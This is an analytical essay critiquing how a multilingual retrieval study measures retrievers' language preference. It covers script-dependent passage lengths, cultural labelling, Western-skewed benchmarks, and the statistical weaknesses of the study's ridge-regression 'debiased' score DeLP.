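The lengths of MKQA's parallel questions give a rough conversion rate between languages. The median question has 43 characters in English and 16 in Chinese. At that rate, 206 Chinese characters hold about as much as 554 English ones (206 × 43/16). The last column of the table applies the same conversion to other languages. The results are approximate because questions are much shorter than passages.

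| Language | Median passage (characters) | Median question (characters) | Passage length in English characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 624 | 43 | 624 |
| German | 720 | 47 | 659 |
| Finnish | 833 | 46 | 779 |
| Korean | 431 | 22 | 842 |
| Chinese | 206 | 16 | 554 |
| Japanese | 208 | 26 | 344 |
| Thai | 217 | 41 | 228 |

Korean passages have fewer characters than English ones, but they are the longest in the table after adjusting for how many characters each language needs to ask the same question. With the same adjustment, Chinese passages are nearly as long as English ones. Thai passages are still short, because Thai is written with an alphabet and needs almost as many characters as English for the same question, while its median passage has about as many characters as the Chinese one.

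This is because the researchers cut articles in most languages into passages of 100 words, but cut Chinese, Japanese and Thai articles by characters, since those languages don't put spaces between words. The paper gives the limit as 100 characters plus the article's title. The medians of just over 200 suggest that the actual limit was higher, but they are close enough to each other to point to a fixed number of characters. The median therefore reflects both the script and the cutting rule, and is a poor measure of article length.

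The cutting rule also affects corpus size. The Japanese edition has slightly more passages than the English one but, after the conversion, only about 60% as much text. Park and colleagues use the number of passages and their median length in characters as predictors in DeLP, so neither predictor measures quite what its name suggests.

Counting bytes, as some search engines do, would not measure how much content a passage holds. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the web, most Chinese, Japanese and Thai characters take three bytes and most English ones take one. The median passage would be roughly 600 to 650 bytes in all four languages, even though the Thai passage holds about a third as much content as the English one.

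## Cultural salience and the place a question is about

Culture can affect a preference score through how famous an item is or through the place a question is about. Nihari, a slow-cooked stew, for example, is famous in Pakistan but little known in Italy. The question "What is the capital of France?" is about one country, no matter how famous Paris is.

Cultural salience and the place a question is about can both look like a preference. A model that is more likely to complete an Urdu sentence with "lasagna" than with "nihari" may do so because its training data contains more text about lasagna, not because it favours Western food.

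The place a question is about matters mainly for retrievers. Suppose 80% of the relevant documents for questions about the United States are in English and 20% are in Korean, and the reverse is true for questions about Korea. If a retriever with no language preference were tested on 90 questions about the United States and 10 about Korea, 74% of the documents it returned would be in English (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20). With 10 questions about the United States and 90 about Korea, the share would be 26%.

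### One cultural language for each question

Park and colleagues estimate this mix of subjects with their cultural prior. GPT-4o mini reads the English version of each question and picks the local language of the question's main place or culture from a list of thirteen. Its instructions limit English to questions that are about English-speaking places, are global, or concern several countries. A comparison of the French and German economies therefore counts as English.

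The English label thus covers both questions about American television and questions that aren't about any particular place. The topic of a global question gives no reason for English documents to rank higher. If they still do, that may be a real preference, and a correction that treats the question as culturally English could remove it. GPT-4o mini also labels whether each question is specific to a culture, which could separate these two kinds of question, but the cultural prior uses only the language. The instructions don't cover places whose language is not among the thirteen, such as Poland or Turkey.

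Under the instructions, the label also depends on where the evidence "SHOULD exist" in a fair, localized setting. The question about the capital of France is therefore labeled French, even though English Wikipedia has the answer too. The label describes an ideal collection rather than the actual one, which is where the distortion in a score comes from.

Park and colleagues measure how often the two agree by calculating, for each label, the share of questions that have a gold page in the matching Wikipedia edition. The last column of the table gives the simplest fraction that rounds to each percentage.

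| Language assigned | Questions with a local gold page (%) | Simplest matching fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 25.00 | 1/4 |
| French | 21.74 | 5/23 |
| Arabic | 21.43 | 3/14 |
| Spanish | 18.52 | 5/27 |
| German | 16.67 | 1/6 |
| Japanese | 14.29 | 1/7 |
| Korean | 12.50 | 1/8 |
| Chinese | 6.67 | 1/15 |

All eight percentages match fractions with denominators of 27 or less, which would be very unlikely if each language had hundreds of questions. The true counts may be multiples of these, such as 2 out of 8 for Russian, but they are probably small. If only 15 questions have the Chinese label, one more gold page would double the Chinese figure, so the gap between Russian and Chinese may be due to chance.

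All gold pages come from English Wikipedia. Park and colleagues write that about 20% of these questions have gold pages "only" in the local edition, but the table can show only that the local edition also has a version of those pages.

Small counts would also mean that the cultural prior is very high for English and close to zero for every other language. The reported gold-availability prior follows the same pattern, and the two correlate almost equally with MLRS (0.916 and 0.914 for one encoder), so both may measure little more than whether a language is English.

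### The president during the Korean War

Park and colleagues also use the cultural label in DELTA, a search method that adds local cues to a question before retrieval. DELTA combines the original wording, an English translation, likely page titles in both languages, alternative names and a hint about the region. The higher GPT-4o mini's confidence that a question belongs to a particular culture, the more often DELTA repeats the local wording, up to three times.

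These cues can help. For a Korean question about when South Korea last had the Olympics, DELTA found a passage on the Games held there, and the generator correctly answered 2018. A plain English translation of the question led to a passage about South Korea's participation in the Olympics, and the generator answered 1988.

The cues hurt performance on the question "who is the president during the korean war". DELTA added the title "President of South Korea during the Korean War", and the top passage was about Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president from 1948 to 1960. The system answered "Syngman Rhee", but the benchmark's reference answers are Harry S. Truman and Dwight D. Eisenhower, the American presidents during the war.

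Park and colleagues attribute the error to an ambiguous question and overly strong local cues. But the language model that wrote the cues had already resolved the ambiguity by including "Syngman Rhee" and "President Rhee" among the alternative names. The retriever was searching for an answer that another model had supplied, so the result provides little evidence about the retriever's own language preference.

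The benchmark counts Rhee as wrong, but someone asking in Korean may well mean him. The question began as an English search, and an American who asks about "the president" probably means the American one. The place a question is about can therefore change when the question is translated, but Park and colleagues label only the English version and apply that label to all thirteen languages. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) finds that models draw on different cultural contexts when the same open-ended question is asked in different languages.

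### Benchmarks built from Western facts

Many older benchmarks had a similar tilt. Researchers tested what early language models knew with LAMA, in which a model fills the gap in sentences such as "The capital of England is ___". Its facts come from T-REx, a collection of facts that also appear in the opening summaries of English Wikipedia articles. Researchers translated LAMA into 53 languages as mLAMA and found that a multilingual model recalled more facts when asked in English.

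Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *DLAMA*, examined 26 types of fact about people and places and found that 57.1% of the facts in T-REx and 63.6% of the facts in LAMA concerned 21 Western countries. In mLAMA, French was the right answer to 60% of the questions about a person's native language, so a model that always answered "French" would get 60% of them right without knowing anything about the person.

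They then built a benchmark with roughly equal numbers of facts about Western countries and about Arab, Asian or South American countries. On mLAMA, an English model answering in English had beaten an Arabic model answering in Arabic by 13.5 points (37.9% to 24.4%). On the new benchmark's balanced set of Arab and Western facts, the English model led by only 1.9 points (29.6% to 27.7%). The Arabic model did better on Arab facts and the English model did better on Western facts.

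The mix of countries can't explain the whole change. The English model scored 31.3% on the Western facts in the new set, so even a test made up entirely of those facts would not have produced its old score of 37.9%. The new benchmark also uses a different selection of facts and, unlike the old one, accepts several correct answers. A model also doesn't always do best on the culture closest to its language. On the Asian set, the same English model scored 38.3% on Asian facts and 31.9% on Western ones.

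Balancing the facts also didn't remove the advantage of asking in English. The multilingual model mBERT answered 21.2% of the questions about Arab countries correctly in English and 13.7% in Arabic. The subject is the same in both cases, so this gap must come from the model, the wording of the prompts or the translation.

Newer benchmarks pay more attention to the mix of cultures. *Position* (2026) cites a finding that 28% of the questions in Global MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, require culturally sensitive knowledge. Even so, scores by country are easy to misread as preferences. *CultureForest* (2026) tests whether models can apply the social norms of 53 countries and regions, ranks the countries by each model's score, and calls the result a "regional preference structure". A low score shows that a model applies that country's norms poorly, which can happen without any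 preference.

The rankings are similar across models. The correlations between them are mostly between 0.52 and 0.76 when models judge whether suggested behaviours are appropriate, and rise to between 0.72 and 0.98 when models write their own answers. *CultureForest* interprets the rise as convergence between models, but the scoring also changes, because a single small model grades all the written answers. Some countries' norms may be easier to satisfy, or easier for that grader to recognise, and either would make the rankings more alike.

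### Arab and Western names in two languages

Fame is easier to study with single names than with whole questions. For *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) built CAMeL-2, a collection of 58,086 items in both Arabic and English that covers Arab and Western foods, drinks, places, first names, authors, sports clubs and places of worship. They also collected 367 contexts from social media, each with a gap where an item can go.

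In one test, the context suits only an Arab item, as in a sentence about visiting "the Arab city of ___". The researchers pair Arab items with Western ones, and the score is how often the model gives the Western item a higher probability. A model that used the context correctly would score close to zero. Scores were lower in English than in Arabic in nearly all cases, falling to 15–30% for names and places. Models did poorly on food and drink in both languages.

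These scores don't control for how well known the places are. Nearly all the Arab places come from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and include villages and neighbourhoods, while the Western ones come from Wikidata. If the Arab places are more obscure, a model could give them lower probabilities for that reason alone. Obscurity can't easily explain the difference between the languages, because both versions of the test use the same list of places.

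In the other test, a model reads a passage and has to pick out the item the passage mentions. The table shows Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in percent.

| Type of item | Arab items, in Arabic | Western items, in Arabic | Arab items, in English | Western items, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
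| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

The large gaps in Arabic almost disappear in English, although accuracy in English is too high to allow much of a gap. The Western advantage also depends on the type of entity. In the three large models for which Naous and Xu give full results, it is at least 8 points for places and women's names, but it varies for other types. AceGPT, a model with extra training in Arabic, was better at finding Arab foods, drinks, authors and sports clubs than Western ones.

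### Frequent words that are also names

Naous and Xu counted how often each item occurs in mC4, a public collection of web pages, because the models' own training data is secret. Accuracy was highest for items with about 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences. It was lower for some items with fewer than ten and for those with more than a million, and the drop above a million was much steeper in Arabic than in English. If the gaps came from too little exposure, the most frequent Arab names should have been the easiest.

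Many of these very frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. The dish name makloube also means "flipped", and one place name means "proposed". English capitalizes most names, which distinguishes "Mark" from "mark", but Arabic has no capitals. In Naous and Xu's example, a model finds makloube in an English passage but misses it in the Arabic original. It finds lasagna in both, because the Arabic spelling of "lasagna" has no other meaning.

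The researchers tested this explanation on the 100 most frequent places in each country. Most of the largest models were close to 90% accurate on Arab places whose names have no other meaning, about the same as Llama's accuracy on Western places. The same models barely reached 70% on places whose names are also ordinary words. Much of the apparent preference for Western places therefore seems to be difficulty with ambiguous words.

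Other languages that use the Arabic script also cause confusion. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled the same as the Persian word for "weight". The more often an Arab name occurred in Persian, Urdu, Kurdish, Pashto or Tajik text, the worse the models tended to do. The effect was weaker for first names, perhaps because they are also first names in those languages.

Models also did worst on names encoded as a single token, especially ambiguous names. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary by merging frequent sequences of letters, so very common words become single tokens. This makes it hard to separate the effect of single-token encoding from the effects of frequency and ambiguity.

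Exposure to a spelling therefore doesn't always help, but these results don't show that reading more about a town makes a model worse at recognising it. The counts record how often a string of letters occurs, and for a town whose name means "proposed", most occurrences probably have nothing to do with the town, so the model may rarely have read about it. Mozafari and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by removing ambiguous aliases before counting.

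### The same comparison in nine Asian languages

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to nine Asian languages, with 19,530 items and 2,173 contexts. It measured how often four models gave a Western item a higher probability than an Asian one. The rate was mostly 30–40% in contexts that suited only the Asian item, and only slightly higher in neutral contexts, such as "I'm definitely eating ___ today".

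A high score in a context about Korea is a mistake, but in a neutral context either item is acceptable, and a model with no preference would score about 50%. Neutral-context scores only slightly above 30–40% suggest that the models usually favoured the Asian item in that context too. Their main weakness seems to be that they hardly respond to context, and a general preference for Western items would not produce this pattern.

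The extraction test supports the same conclusion. In many cases, the models found Asian items more accurately than Western ones, by up to about 19 points in Japanese. Vietnamese and Urdu were exceptions for Llama and Qwen. The pattern in Arabic therefore doesn't hold for non-Western languages in general.

Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean when it had to fit an item to a context. Naous and colleagues suspect it had more relevant training data, but its developers don't publish that data, so the researchers examined the models' vocabularies, which reflect the text used to build them. Models with more tokens in a language's script tended to do better. This is indirect evidence about exposure to a script, but only weak evidence about exposure to particular foods or names.

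### Tracing cultural outputs to training data

*Position* argues that evaluation alone can't show where in a model's development cultural failures arise. With an open training corpus, researchers can at least look for the text that led to an answer. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this with OLMo-7B in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same with sentences about clothing.

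For each food or garment, the researchers look for documents that link it to a given culture. A document counts if it mentions that culture at least as often as all others combined and the item appears within 2,048 tokens of a mention of the culture. If it mentions the culture less often than that, but at least half as often as all others combined, the item and the culture must appear within two sentences of each other. The researchers then calculate the share of all documents mentioning the item that meet this test. They call the link "memorized" if the share for one culture is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the cultures that received the item.

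By this rule, 46% of the distinct foods and 26% of the distinct garments had a memorized link to some culture. The number of such foods for a culture correlated at 0.67 with the number of documents mentioning that culture. However, an item that the model gave to six or seven cultures can never pass this rule, because none of six or seven numbers can be 2.6 standard deviations above their average. A separate rule covers items given to five or fewer cultures.

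Memorized items made up only about 4% of the answers about food and under 1% of those about clothing. Items that the model named for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken or jeans, made up 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers. Nearly all the garments in this group appeared in the corpus at least 1,000 times more often than the memorized ones. Someone counting the answers might report that the model prefers Western clothes, when it may be producing the most common words for clothing.

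The model also assigned items from one culture to people from another, such as a kimono to a Korean neighbour. This happened more often with items from cultures with many documents on food or clothing. All these results are correlations, so they can identify text that may have led to an answer but can't confirm that it did.

### Estimating fame and exposure from the same text

Although salience concerns people and training exposure concerns a corpus, researchers estimate both from the web. Mozafari and colleagues used Wikipedia pageviews, which tended to rise with exposure. Keleg and Magdy estimated a subject's importance from the length of its Wikipedia article. They chose length over the number of visits so that subjects from underrepresented groups could still rank highly. But a long article is also training text, so it adds to both estimates.

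The causes are tangled too, because people write more about famous things, and what they write makes those things more famous.

Separating text by language doesn't separate it by culture, because text in one language can describe another culture. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found Arabic Wikipedia the most Western-skewed of the Arabic corpora they examined. A model trained on additional Arabic text could therefore learn mainly about Western subjects from it.

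Asking people measures salience without counting text. Li and colleagues recruited 257 people born in eight of the cultures and asked whether each item came from their culture or was emblematic of it. The answers agreed fairly well with the memorized links, scoring 0.845 for clothing and 0.670 for food, where 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreements are more useful for distinguishing salience from exposure. For example, business suits had a memorized link to Japan, but people did not consider them emblematic of it.

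The survey could find such cases in only one direction, because people judged only items that the model had produced. A dish that everyone in a region knows but few people write about would be high in salience and low in exposure, so the model would probably never have mentioned it.

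## Removing structural factors by regression

English is high on pool exposure, gold availability and the cultural prior, so correcting for these factors one at a time could subtract the same advantage several times. To calculate DeLP, Park and colleagues therefore use a single regression to predict MLRS from these three factors, corpus size and passage length.

### Seven numbers for each pair of languages

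The regression uses pairs of a question language and a document language. Each pair has an MLRS score and seven numbers that describe it. The table gives these numbers for Korean questions and two document languages.

| Predictor | Japanese documents | Korean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Exposure (share of the top fifty) | 10.4% | 17.4% |
| Corpus size | 27 million passages | 1.6 million passages |
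| Median passage length | 208 characters | 431 characters |
| Reported gold availability | 1.40% | 0.83% |
| Cultural prior | not published | not published |
| Same-language indicator | 0 | 1 |

The constant sets a starting level for the prediction. The same-language indicator is 1 when the question and the document share a language and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues take the logarithm of each of the other five predictors, after adding a tiny amount to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are equal steps, so a rise in exposure from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 20% to 40%. This keeps a few very large values from dominating the fit.

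In practice, only exposure and the indicator depend on the language of the question. Corpus size, passage length and the cultural prior depend only on the language of the document. Gold availability effectively does too, because all translations of a question share the same gold pages.

### Ridge regression, the residual and re-centring

The predicted score is a weighted sum of the seven numbers. Instead of minimising only the squared errors, as an ordinary regression does, Park and colleagues use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights:

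quantity to minimise = sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

The penalty helps when predictors rise and fall together. An ordinary regression may then give two of them very large weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel, and a small change in the data can swap their signs. Ridge regression keeps the weights moderate but fits the data less closely.

How much of a structural factor's effect ridge regression removes depends on λ. With one predictor, measured from its average, the ridge weight is the ordinary weight multiplied by S/(S + λ), where S is the predictor's sum of squared deviations from that average. The published table covers eight languages, which gives 64 pairs. In eight of those pairs both languages are the same, so S for the same-language indicator is 7. Same-language pairs have an average MLRS of 44.6 and the others 37.4, a gap of 7.2 points. If the indicator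 were the only predictor, a λ of 1 would remove 6.3 points of the gap, while a λ of 7 would remove only 3.6 and leave half the gap in the residual.

The last two steps are:

residual = MLRS − predicted score

DeLP = residual + average MLRS

Adding the average back only puts the scores back on a familiar scale. For example, French questions paired with English documents have an MLRS of 47.8 and a DeLP of 41.2. The average MLRS over the 64 pairs is 38.3, so the residual is 2.9 and the regression must have predicted about 45.

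Park and colleagues fit the regression separately for each of the three encoders and average the results. The three sets of scores are very similar, but their agreement is weak confirmation because BGE-m3 supplies the initial list for all three.

### The reported result

Park and colleagues report that the correction reduces the correlation between the score and exposure from over 0.99 to about 0.14, and also sharply reduces the score's correlations with gold availability and the cultural prior. They report that the preference for English largely disappears and that "the strongest signal consistently moves to the diagonal", where the question and document share a language. They conclude that retrievers fundamentally favour documents in the language of the question.

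Their own table supports this only in part.

| Question language | Same-language documents, MLRS | Same-language documents, DeLP | English documents, MLRS | English documents, DeLP | Highest DeLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.8 | 50.1 | – | – | English |
| Chinese | 45.8 | 50.6 | 45.4 | 38.7 | Chinese |
| Japanese | 45.5 | 49.2 | 45.4 | 38.7 | Japanese |
| Portuguese | 39.8 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 40.6 | Portuguese |
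| Korean | 42.2 | 43.4 | 44.4 | 37.7 | Japanese |
| French | 43.7 | 40.1 | 47.8 | 41.2 | English |
| Italian | 41.7 | 39.1 | 47.3 | 40.6 | English |
| Spanish | 41.3 | 38.2 | 47.4 | 40.7 | English |

Same-language documents have the highest DeLP for four of the eight question languages. They already had the highest MLRS for three of those four, so the correction adds only Portuguese to the list. English documents still score highest for French, Italian and Spanish questions.

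Some of the new rankings are hard to believe. For Spanish questions, Chinese documents have a DeLP of 40.4 and Japanese ones 39.8, both above Spanish documents at 38.2. Yet the retriever's top fifty for a Spanish question contains, on average, about nine Spanish documents and fewer than one Chinese document.

### One correction for each document language

Subtracting MLRS from DeLP gives the size of the correction for each pair of question and document languages. In the 56 pairs where the two languages differ, the correction hardly depends on the question's language. It is always −6.7 for English documents. For each of the other document languages, it varies by at most a tenth of a point, apart from one Korean figure that is inconsistent with the paper's detailed results for the separate encoders.

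The table averages over the seven other question languages.

| Document language | Lowest and highest exposure (%) | Average MLRS | Correction | Average DeLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.3–4.8 | 34.5 | +6.3 | 40.8 |
| Japanese | 1.4–10.4 | 35.3 | +5.4 | 40.7 |
| English | 23.1–29.9 | 46.4 | −6.7 | 39.7 |
| Korean | 1.5–4.8 | 34.5 | +2.7 | 37.2 |
| Portuguese | 5.1–9.3 | 36.5 | −0.1 | 36.4 |
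| Spanish | 6.9–13.3 | 37.5 | −1.5 | 36.0 |
| French | 7.5–12.3 | 37.7 | −2.0 | 35.7 |
| Italian | 6.1–10.6 | 36.9 | −1.3 | 35.6 |

On average, Chinese and Japanese replace English as the highest-scoring languages. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the retriever prefers Chinese and Japanese documents for questions in other languages.

A constant correction doesn't fit the published formula, which includes exposure for each pair. Japanese documents make up 1.4% of the list for English questions and 10.4% for Korean ones, but the correction is 5.4 in both cases. Either the weight on exposure was close to zero, or the calculation used one average exposure for each document language. A weight near zero would be surprising, since exposure predicts MLRS better than any other variable in the regression.

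Because the correction is constant, it does not change any comparison within a document language. English documents score 3.5 points higher for French questions than for Korean ones, both before and after the correction, and their exposure is also higher for French questions (29.9% versus 23.1%). For each of the eight document languages, exposure and DeLP still correlate at 0.97 or higher across the other question languages.

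The overall correlation can still be low, because the corrections push low-exposure languages such as Chinese above medium-exposure ones such as French. This breaks the trend between languages but not the trend within each language. The correlation of 0.14 is also only for the 56 pairs with different languages. Over all 64 pairs, it is 0.47.

### Why the same-language scores stay high

Same-language pairs average 44.6 both before and after the correction. An ordinary regression with a constant and a same-language indicator could not give this result, because it would set the indicator's weight so that the residuals of the same-language pairs averaged zero. Their average DeLP would then equal the overall average of 38.3, and the high diagonal, the paper's main finding, would disappear however strongly the retriever favoured the language of the question.

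Park and colleagues include the indicator so that the regression doesn't attribute the effect of same-language matching to the other factors. That is a good reason to include it, but their formula then subtracts the indicator's contribution along with those of the other factors. A preference for the question's language therefore shows up in DeLP only if the regression fails to capture it.

The ridge penalty can cause that failure. Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, point out that residuals from a penalised regression are generally correlated with the predictors, unlike those from ordinary regression. They studied a different use of the penalty, in which researchers shrink the weights of the control variables and read the result from one unpenalised weight. In one simulation the true effect was 0.1,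 and the penalised regression overestimated it by 0.048 on average. Its intervals contained the true value in 35% of the simulated data sets, compared with 96% for ordinary regression. Because the controls' weights had been shrunk, part of the controls' influence was included in the estimated effect, whereas in DeLP it remains in the residual.

The size of the same-language lead therefore depends on λ, and Park and colleagues don't give its value. They say only that they used one value for all three encoders and did not tune it for performance. They also don't say whether they put the predictors on a common scale first, which matters because the penalty for a weight of 2 is the same whatever units its predictor is in.

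The correction for Portuguese is also unexplained. For six of the eight languages, the same-language correction is 1.4 to 1.7 points lower than the correction for the same documents with foreign questions, as expected from an indicator with a weight of about 1.6. For English the two are almost equal, and for Portuguese the same-language correction is 6.4 points higher. One indicator with one weight can't produce all three results. If Portuguese had followed the six, its same-language score would be about 38.1 instead of 46.1, below its scores for English, Chinese and Japanese documents. Same-language documents would then score highest for the same three question languages as in the raw scores. The jump for Portuguese appears with all three encoders, so it isn't an averaging error. Park and colleagues link to their code from the project page, and rerunning it with the intermediate values printed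 would probably explain it.

### What the logarithms do to the fit

The random-shuffle calculation described earlier implies that MLRS rises roughly linearly with exposure, and slightly faster at high exposure. The logarithm of exposure instead rises more slowly at high exposure. It increases by the same amount from 1.5% to 3% as from 15% to 30%, whereas the shuffle formula gives an MLRS increase of about half a point over the first range and seven points over the second.

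The table shows how much this matters by comparing two single-predictor regressions of the eight scores for English questions, one on the logarithm of exposure and one on exposure itself. The last column gives the published DeLP minus the average MLRS of 38.3.

| Document language | Exposure (%) | MLRS | Residual, logarithm | Residual, plain exposure | Published DeLP minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
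| English | 44.1 | 56.8 | +8.0 | +0.3 | +11.8 |
| French | 10.0 | 37.6 | −3.8 | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| Spanish | 9.9 | 37.5 | −3.9 | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Italian | 8.3 | 36.8 | −3.7 | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| Portuguese | 7.7 | 36.5 | −3.5 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Korean | 1.6 | 33.9 | +1.7 | +0.3 | −1.6 |
| Japanese | 1.4 | 34.2 | +2.5 | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Chinese | 1.3 | 34.0 | +2.8 | +0.5 | +2.0 |

Taking the logarithm of exposure alone produces most of the published pattern, with a high score for same-language documents, a boost for Chinese and Japanese, and low scores for the four Romance languages. Only Korean has the wrong sign. With plain exposure, no residual is larger than 0.7. This shows that a curve of the wrong shape can leave residuals that look like preferences, but it doesn't reproduce DeLP, whose regression has more predictors.

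A linear regression on untransformed exposure across all 64 pairs leaves same-language pairs about half a point above the rest, compared with 6.8 points in DeLP. It is doubtful that exposure should be adjusted for, so the smaller gap does not show that the retriever has almost no same-language preference.

### Exposure as a mediator

Exposure is a language's share of the top fifty passages the retriever returned. Korean passages make up 1.2% of the collection but 17.4% of the top fifty for Korean questions. Some of that increase comes from the subjects of the passages, and some probably from the retriever matching Korean with Korean more easily. In Sharma and colleagues' balanced collection, documents in the query's language took 68% of the top places, which suggests that the effect of same-language matching is substantial. A same-language preference would therefore raise exposure, which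 raises MLRS.

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains which variables to add to a regression. A researcher should block every path that creates a false association between cause and outcome, and leave open every path through which the cause affects the outcome. This rules out adjusting for a mediator or for anything it influences, because adjusting for a mediator's effects partly adjusts for the mediator itself. Park and colleagues' correlation of 0.99 is consistent with exposure distorting the score, but also with the retriever's preference driving both exposure and the score.

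Holding such a variable fixed can also create new distortions. Cinelli and colleagues describe the birth-weight paradox, in which babies of smokers die more often than other babies overall, but less often among babies with a low birth weight. Smoking, malnutrition and birth defects are all causes of low birth weight. A light baby whose mother doesn't smoke is therefore more likely than a smoker's light baby to have one of the other problems, which may be more dangerous.

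Comparing language pairs with equal exposure has a similar effect. Korean documents make up 17% of the list even though their collection is tiny, so they need a strong match with the question. French documents could reach the same share with a weaker match because the French collection is eight times as large. Among pairs with equal exposure, those with smaller collections therefore tend to have stronger language matches.

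Corpus size doesn't have this problem, because it was fixed before the retriever ran. Regressing on corpus size but not exposure would keep more of the retriever's behaviour in the score, but also more of the distortion, since the total number of passages poorly predicts how many concern the question.

### Eight languages and five predictors

For claims about languages, DeLP has a sample size of eight, the number of languages it covers, even though it has 2,827 questions in each language and fifty documents for every question.

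*Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects* (Bryan and Jenkins, 2015) describes the same problem in social surveys, which often cover thousands of people in each of twenty or thirty countries. Such data can reliably show how age or education affects a person's answers, but they are much worse at showing the effect of a country's institutions. The paper explains this by splitting the analysis into two steps. A researcher first estimates a level for each country, then regresses those levels on the countries' characteristics, so the sample size in the second step is the number of countries. With few countries, the usual methods also understate the uncertainty, so chance differences can look significant.

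Applying the same two steps to DeLP would leave eight language averages and five predictors, if exposure also enters as one average per language. In an ordinary regression, five predictors unrelated to the scores would still typically explain 5/7, or 71%, of the variation among eight averages. The ridge penalty reduces this, but the data would still provide little information about whether a retriever favours a language as such. Extending the table to all thirteen languages would help by lowering the share explained by chance to 5/12, or 42%.

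Several of the predictors are also nearly equivalent to an indicator for English. Reported gold availability is 73.3% for English and at most 1.4% for the other languages in Park and colleagues' table. On a log scale, English is still four units above Japanese, which is only one unit above Thai, the lowest. The cultural prior is similarly skewed toward English because global questions count as English.

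Suppose a retriever really does give every English document a bonus, whatever the question and wherever the answer is. English would have both higher scores and high gold availability, so the regression would attribute the bonus to gold availability. English would then lose its lead, just as it would if the lead came entirely from the benchmark. DeLP therefore can't distinguish between these two explanations, although it was built to do so. Distinguishing them would require a benchmark whose answers are mostly in another language or spread evenly across languages.

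### Controls that miss what they stand for

Adding a variable to a regression removes only as much of a factor as the variable captures. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with a simulation of ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings over 120 days. Both rise on hot days, so they have a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature brings the correlation to −0.02. But controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, when only 40% of the variation in the ratings reflects the actual temperature, leaves a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, this false link was statistically significant 92% of the time.

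A larger sample makes this problem worse because the regression can then detect weaker associations, including those due to the part of the confound that the poor measurement did not capture. With 30,000 observations, modest correlations of 0.2 and the same poor measurement, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false positive rate of 76%, when it should be 5%. Even with good measurement (80% instead of 40%), the rate is 25%.

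Passage length is the clearest example of how rough the controls in DeLP are. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have the shortest passages in characters and are the only languages that the correction raises. Measured by content, Korean passages are among the longest and Chinese ones are close to English. If the regression predicts lower scores for short passages, part of the boost for these languages comes from their writing systems. Low exposure could also explain the boost, and the published results don't separate the two.

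*Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists many papers whose claim to have "controlled for" something is unjustified for reasons like these. Calling a score "debiased" risks the same overstatement.

### Reading a weight instead of a residual

Ecologists have long argued about whether to use residuals as corrected data. Freckleton (2002), in *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology*, criticises the habit of running one regression to remove an unwanted influence and then analysing the residuals. If the unwanted influence and the factor of interest are correlated, the first regression attributes all the variation they share to the unwanted influence, so the second underestimates the effect of the factor of interest. Including both in one regression estimates the effect of each while accounting for their correlation.

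Palaeontologists have had a similar dispute over how to estimate the number of species that lived in each period. Periods with more surviving rock yield more fossils, and some researchers have used residuals to remove this effect. *'Residual diversity estimates' do not correct for sampling bias in palaeodiversity data* used simulations to show that this method gives biased results, and recommends multiple regression with sampling as one of the predictors. The method's main fault was sorting the two data series independently before fitting. DeLP doesn't do this, but the recommendation to use multiple regression still applies.

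Park and colleagues' regression already includes the same-language indicator. Its weight directly estimates the same-language preference with the other factors held constant, and an ordinary regression would give a margin of error for it, but they don't report the weight. Dubois and colleagues' length-controlled win rates are closer to this approach, since they keep the term for the model and set the term for length to zero. DeLP treats whatever no term explains as the preference, so any error in the formula becomes part of the measured preference.

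A weight would not fix the other problems. If the regression includes exposure, the weight would still measure only the part of the preference that doesn't act through exposure.

### The stress test

Park and colleagues also calculated DeLP in their experiment that shifted the gold answers from Korean to English. The retriever stays the same in this experiment, so a score that measures only the retriever's own preference should not change.

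| Score | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MLRS | 10.35 | 3.27 |
| DeLP | 9.56 | 3.02 |

The correction reduces the variation by only 7.6%. Park and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 and take the result as support for DeLP's robustness. The p-values show that the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is large enough to matter. A range of 9.56 points is wider than the gap of about five points between the highest and lowest document languages in the corrected averages. A different mix of gold answers could therefore change the ranking of languages for the same retriever.

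The stress test is more informative than the drop in correlation. A regression reduces the correlation between its residuals and its predictors almost by definition, so a low correlation on the data used for the fit is weak evidence that the method works. The stress test deliberately changes a structural factor and checks whether the score changes too. The score changes nearly as much as it did before the regression.

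### The case for regression

Anyone can apply this method to published results, because it needs only a table of scores and some counts that describe the benchmark. It doesn't require running a retriever, translating documents or writing new questions. Unlike dividing by a pool share, it can adjust for several factors at once. Researchers must also name the factors they consider structural, so others can object to particular ones, such as exposure in this case.

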